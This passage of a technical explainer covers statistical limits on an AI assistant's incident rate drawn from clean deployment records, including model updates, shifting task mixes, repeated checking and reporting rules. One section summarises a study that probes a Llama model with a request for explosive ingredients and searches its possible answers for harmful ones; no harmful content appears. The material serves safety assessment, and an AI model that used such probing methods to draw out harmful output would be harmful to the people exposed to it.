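Doubt of up to about 4% weakens the claim moderately, but doubt of 5% makes the clean record almost useless. Few assessors could say whether their doubt is 4% or 5%, so the method is more useful for checking how fragile a claim is than for producing a limit to publish. Salako and Zhao recommend varying the inputs to see how much the answer changes.

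More sessions without incidents do not solve the problem. If the assessor has 1% doubt, their confidence that the incident rate is at most 2 in 10 million changes as follows.

| Clean sessions | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 97.6% |
| 100 million | 98.8% |
| 1 billion | 97.1% |
| 5 billion | 38% |
| 10 billion | 0.4% |

The assessor's confidence falls because the least favourable prior gives every good system an incident rate of exactly 1 in a billion. Such a system would average five incidents in 5 billion sessions, so a clean record of that length becomes surprising even from a good system. If she allowed that the system may have no faults, her confidence would instead rise steadily towards the ceiling of θ/(θ + φ). Salako and Zhao think that allowance is reasonable for a simple reactor protection system, but not for driving software that relies on machine learning. An AI assistant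 is more like the driving software.

A suspiciously long clean record has ordinary explanations too. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy and checking procedures that miss failures. A disconnected monitor would also produce a clean record.

A few failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than none would. A failure among many successes proves that the results are not perfectly correlated, because otherwise the software would have failed every time. With enough further successes, her confidence can approach 100%, though each failure greatly increases the number she needs. But if the failures are isolated and φ is at least θ, the guaranteed confidence is zero no matter how many successes follow.

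An operator that has recorded no failures could instead limit how long a burst can last, for example by stopping the assistant automatically when an incident occurs. If this keeps the average burst to at most 100 incidents, the last term of the formula becomes φe^(−pn/100), which does shrink as clean sessions accumulate. With 5% doubt, the limit falls from 1 in 16 to 6.6 in 10 million. The automatic stop works only if the monitor detects the incidents, so the operator would have to test both. The calculation also assumes that the failure probability and the correlation stay the same throughout the record, but a single software update could change either.

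## When the system and its use keep changing

Over five months, a company may update its assistant several times, and new customers may bring new kinds of work, so the incident rate will probably change. If incidents are still independent, a record of zero incidents puts an upper bound only on the average rate over those months.

### A limit on the past average

Suppose the incident rate is λ₁ over the first T₁ sessions and λ₂ over the next T₂. Because incidents are independent, the chances of a clean record in each stretch multiply:

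P(0) = e^(−λ₁T₁) × e^(−λ₂T₂) = e^(−(λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂))

The same argument works for any number of stretches, however short, so the rate can also change continuously. If Λ is the rate summed over the whole exposure, the chance of zero incidents is e^(−Λ). Lindon and Kallus (2024) use this model in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* to monitor customer calls and crash reports after a product change, because their rates vary with usage and outages.

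The 95% limit on Λ is still 3.00, so the limit on risk per session after 10 million clean sessions is still 3 in 10 million, but it now applies only to the average risk. Every session could have carried that risk, or the first 9 million could have carried none and the last million a risk of 3 in a million each. A clean record is equally probable in both cases, but in the second the current risk is ten times the average. Plotting the whole p-value function doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it also depends only on Λ.

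The record alone puts no limit on the incident rate in the next period. If tomorrow's update will cause an incident in one of every hundred sessions, the record up to tonight is just as likely to be clean as if the update will cause none. Any claim about the future needs a further assumption that connects it to the past.

### An update halfway through

Suppose the company replaced the assistant's model after 5 million of its 10 million clean sessions. Customers now use only the new version, which has 5 million clean sessions. The 95% limit for the new version is 3.00 divided by 5 million, or 6 in 10 million, which is twice the limit for the whole record.

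The old version's limit is also 6 in 10 million. The operator can publish both limits at 95% confidence without adjusting for having made two claims, because both follow from the single claim that Λ is at most 3.00. But the two versions can't both be at their limits, because Λ would then be 6 and the chance of seeing no incidents would be 0.25%.

Frequent updates make the problem worse. A company that releases a new version every week for 20 weeks has about 500,000 sessions on the latest one, which gives an upper limit of 6 incidents per million sessions. On the morning of a release, the new version has no sessions from which to calculate a limit.

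### What could justify pooling the versions?

The operator can use all 10 million sessions if it is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one. Then λ_old is at least λ_new, so Λ is at least λ_new × 10 million, and the limit of 3 in 10 million applies to the new version.

One possible justification is that an unchanged component prevents most incidents. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system in a driverless car might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the machine-learning software evolves. They also point out that new software changes the failures the safety system has to catch, which weakens this argument.

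Assessors are rarely certain that a new version is no worse than the old one, so Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to cover partial confidence. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for an assessor with 90% prior confidence in the engineering goal. If she is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If she is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if she is 80% confident, about 170 million.

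The table applies their formula to the assistant, with 5 million clean sessions on each version. The assessor is 90% confident that the old version met the goal of 1 incident in a billion sessions.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | 95% limit for the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.76 in 10 million |
| 99% | 0.92 in 10 million |
| 90% | 2.3 in 10 million |
| 80% | 3.6 in 10 million |
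| 50% | 6.4 in 10 million |

If she ignored the old version and was 90% confident that the new one met the goal, its own 5 million sessions would give a limit of 1.5 in 10 million. Pooling gives a lower limit only if she is more than about 95% sure that the new version is no worse. Pooling can give a higher limit despite using more data because the two calculations start from different beliefs. In the pooled calculation, her confidence about meeting the goal applies only to the old version, and it supports the new version only through her belief that the new one is no worse.

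A longer record for the old version can even raise the requirement for the new one. The least favourable prior includes the possibility that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is bad. The longer the old version runs without an incident, the better that possibility fits the record.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, let the assessor state her confidence in the goal before and after a change. In their example, an autonomous vehicle stays in the same city while winter turns to summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because the share of adverse driving scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. With their other inputs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of further winter driving levels off. They leave software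 updates to future work, so an operator should not apply this ratio to a new model.

### Future safety from past safe operation

Even without an update, a limit on the past rate doesn't directly give the probability of an incident in the next period, which an operator needs to know before expanding a service. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate this probability for autonomous vehicles. Their method supports the common practice of starting small and expanding as the clean record grows.

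The argument starts from an assessor's prior confidence, P, that the system has no dangerous faults and so will never cause an incident. If it does have faults, let a be the chance that it would have survived the past exposure without an incident. The probability that it will also survive k times as much future exposure is

(P + (1 − P)a^(1 + k)) / (P + (1 − P)a)

The assessor doesn't know a, so she uses the value that makes this probability lowest. A very faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, and a barely faulty one will probably not fail soon, so the worst case lies between them. If P is 90% and k is 5, the worst value of a is 0.69. After the clean record, the chance that the system is faulty is then about 7%, and a faulty system has an 84% chance of failing in the next period. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of an incident, or a 94% chance of none.

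For the assistant, 10 million sessions without an incident would therefore support 94% confidence that the next 50 million will also have none. Most of this confidence comes from the prior. With a flat prior on the rate, which gives no special weight to a rate of zero, the chance of no incidents in future exposure k times as large as the past exposure is 1/(1 + k), or only 17% when k is 5.

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and tabulate the prior confidence needed for 95% confidence in the future.

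| Future exposure, as a multiple of the past | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7.1% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

The method is therefore most useful for small expansions. It also measures the future in sessions rather than months. When k is 5, five months without an incident cover the next 25 months if use stays constant, but only about the next seven if use has grown steadily from zero and continues to do so.

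The argument requires that the system and the way people use it stay the same, unless the operator can show that any changes do not reduce safety. Future demands must come from the same mix as past ones, so summer driving is not a fair sample for winter. Incidents must also be independent, or rare enough for independence to be a good approximation. The argument fails after a single incident, because the incident proves that the system was not free of faults.

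An AI assistant is unlikely to meet these conditions for long, and 90% confidence that it will never cause an incident would be hard to defend. Bishop and colleagues think such confidence is plausible mainly for simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines and factories.

For complex systems, they suggest replacing "no faults" with a very low failure rate. If the assessor is 90% confident that the assistant's failure rate is at most 1 in a billion, rather than zero, the guaranteed chance of 50 million further clean sessions falls from 94% to 89%. That claim is still useful, but it holds only until the next update unless the operator can show that the update did not make the assistant worse.

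### When the inputs change

A fixed system can also become more dangerous when people start using it differently. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a rigorous bound, but only on the chance that a given model produces harmful output in response to one fixed prompt, with fixed settings and a fixed test for harm.

In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive and generated about 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) at each setting. None of the sampled answers was harmful, and the 95% upper limits on the chance of harm ranged from 3.8% to 5.2% across the settings.

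They then searched the tree of possible answers, following the branches that looked most likely to become harmful, and added up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers they found. This sum is a lower bound on the chance of harm. At a temperature of 0.8 it was about 6 in 10 million, so the model can produce a harmful answer even though the sample contained none. At a temperature of 0.2, the bound was only about 4 in 10^19. In another example, sampling found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

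A bound for one prompt doesn't apply to a different wording of it, and Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work. A deployment record covers a distribution, the mix of sessions users actually had, so the limit has to change if that mix changes.

Suppose 1% of the assistant's 10 million clean sessions were medical questions and the rest were writing tasks. A hospital then signs up, and medical questions become half of all sessions. In the worst case, all the risk was in the medical questions. The record contains only 100,000 of them, so their incident rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000. The limit on the overall rate is now half that, 1.5 in 100,000, which is fifty times the original limit.

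The general rule is to multiply the limit by the largest factor by which any task's share has grown. This works because

new rate = Σ w′ᵢhᵢ ≤ max(w′ᵢ/wᵢ) × Σ wᵢhᵢ

where hᵢ is the incident rate for task i, and wᵢ and w′ᵢ are its old and new shares of sessions. In the driving example, adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9%, so the other scenarios rise from 86% to 91%. The winter limit then rises by only 6%, provided that the failure rate within each group stays the same.

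For a task that nobody brought before, the factor is infinite and the record gives no limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the same point about pre-release tests. If a harmful kind of prompt is almost absent from the test but makes up most of deployment, a clean test gives no information about the harm rate users will see.

Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with one another but only 0.06 with the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks. Attackers also look for whatever the assistant handles worst, so a company can't rely on the share of past sessions that came from attackers.

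### Checking a clean record repeatedly

An operator with a dashboard can check its record every morning and publish a new limit at any time, which raises the error probability of most statistical methods. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) simulates an analyst who checks an ordinary 95% interval for the difference between two systems after every batch of data and stops as soon as the lower end is above zero. When there was no real difference, the analyst found one 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single planned check.

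A run of zeros does not have this problem if the operator fixes the start in advance. The proof is short:

1. While the record is clean, the operator reports that Λ, the rate summed over the exposure so far, is at most 3.00.
2. This report is wrong only after Λ has passed 3.00.
3. To publish a wrong report, the operator must therefore still have had a clean record when Λ reached 3.00.
4. The chance of that is e^(−3.00), or 5%.

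So the chance of ever publishing a wrong limit is at most 5%, however often the operator checks and whatever its reason for stopping. This holds even if the incident rate changes, as long as the operator reports a limit on the average rate so far.

The guarantee covers only reports made before the first incident. If the operator keeps reporting after that, using the ordinary limits for higher counts, each new count adds another chance of a wrong limit. With continuous checking over a long enough exposure, the chance of at least one wrong limit rises to 7.6% if reporting continues until the second incident and 9.4% if it continues until the third.

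Lindon and Kallus construct limits that remain valid at every moment, whatever the count. With one of their settings, the 95% limit on Λ after zero incidents is 4.74 instead of 3.00. An operator that plans to keep publishing after an incident should use this higher limit from the start.

### Choosing the window afterwards

The proof requires a start date fixed in advance, but an operator that has just had an incident will be tempted to start counting again from that point. If it then reports "no incidents since June", whether the limit is valid depends on how it chose the reporting date.

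The limit is still valid if the operator fixed the date in advance and the rate is constant. The time from the last incident to that date then has the same distribution as the time from that date to the next incident, except that it cannot exceed the length of the record. The chance that the time since the last incident is long enough to give a limit below the true rate is therefore still at most 5%.

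The error probability rises when the operator restarts the count after every incident and chooses when to report. Suppose the true rate is 1 in a million. Over 10 million sessions, the expected number of incidents is 10, but the chance of at least one clean run of 3 million sessions or more is 37%. If the operator reports at the end of such a run, its 95% limit will be below the true rate. Over 20 million sessions, the chance of such a run rises to 65%.

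Littlewood and Wright showed that keeping a failure on record after a repair is more conservative than restarting the count, although restarting seems easier to defend because the repaired system may be safer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare how much testing each approach requires. With a uniform prior, software needs 4,602 demands without a failure to show with 99% probability that it will handle the next 46. If it fails once and the assessor assumes that the repair changed nothing, it needs 9,229 demands in total. Restarting from zero takes at most 9,204 in total, because the failure must have come within the first 4,602.

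Assuming that a repair changed nothing is cautious only if the repair did no harm. A faulty repair can make the system worse, so the operator should also publish a separate limit for the repaired version, based only on that version's sessions.

Picking quiet categories has the same effect as picking quiet periods. Suppose an operator tracks 20 independent kinds of incident and expects 3 of each. Each category has a 5% chance of showing zero, so the chance that at least one does is

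1 − (1 − e^(−3))^20 = 64%

The operator could then announce that there were no privacy leaks, for example, although it expected 60 incidents in all. To keep the chance of any wrong limit at 5% across all 20 categories, it should divide the 5% by 20, which raises the limit on the mean count for a category with no incidents from 3.00 to 5.99. It can instead name the category that matters before counting begins and use the ordinary limit for that one.

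### What the report must record

Readers can make these corrections only if the operator publishes enough detail. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents for advanced AI models and found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with the exact numbers of harmful cases and trials. Kaur's reporting template requires both numbers and the unit of trial, but it is meant for tests and has no entries for dates or a stopping rule, which a deployment report needs.

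| Item | Example for the assistant | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Version 1: 5 million sessions. Version 2: 5 million | Calculate a limit for the version now in use |
| Dates | Counting began on 1 March and ended on 31 July. Version 2 replaced version 1 on 16 May | Match incidents to versions and allow for late reports |
| Unit of exposure | One user session. Medical questions were 1% of sessions | Combine records and adjust for a new mix of tasks |
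| Incident definition | The wording and full list of categories on 1 March, with any later changes | See whether the operator narrowed the definition or left out a category |
| Stopping rule | A report each month until the first incident, then limits that allow for repeated checks | Tell whether the operator chose a quiet period |

The operator should publish the start date, the incident definition and the stopping rule before counting begins. If it later changes the definition, it should either recount the earlier sessions under the new one or start a new record. It should also report every category it tracked and any earlier records it abandoned, including those with incidents.
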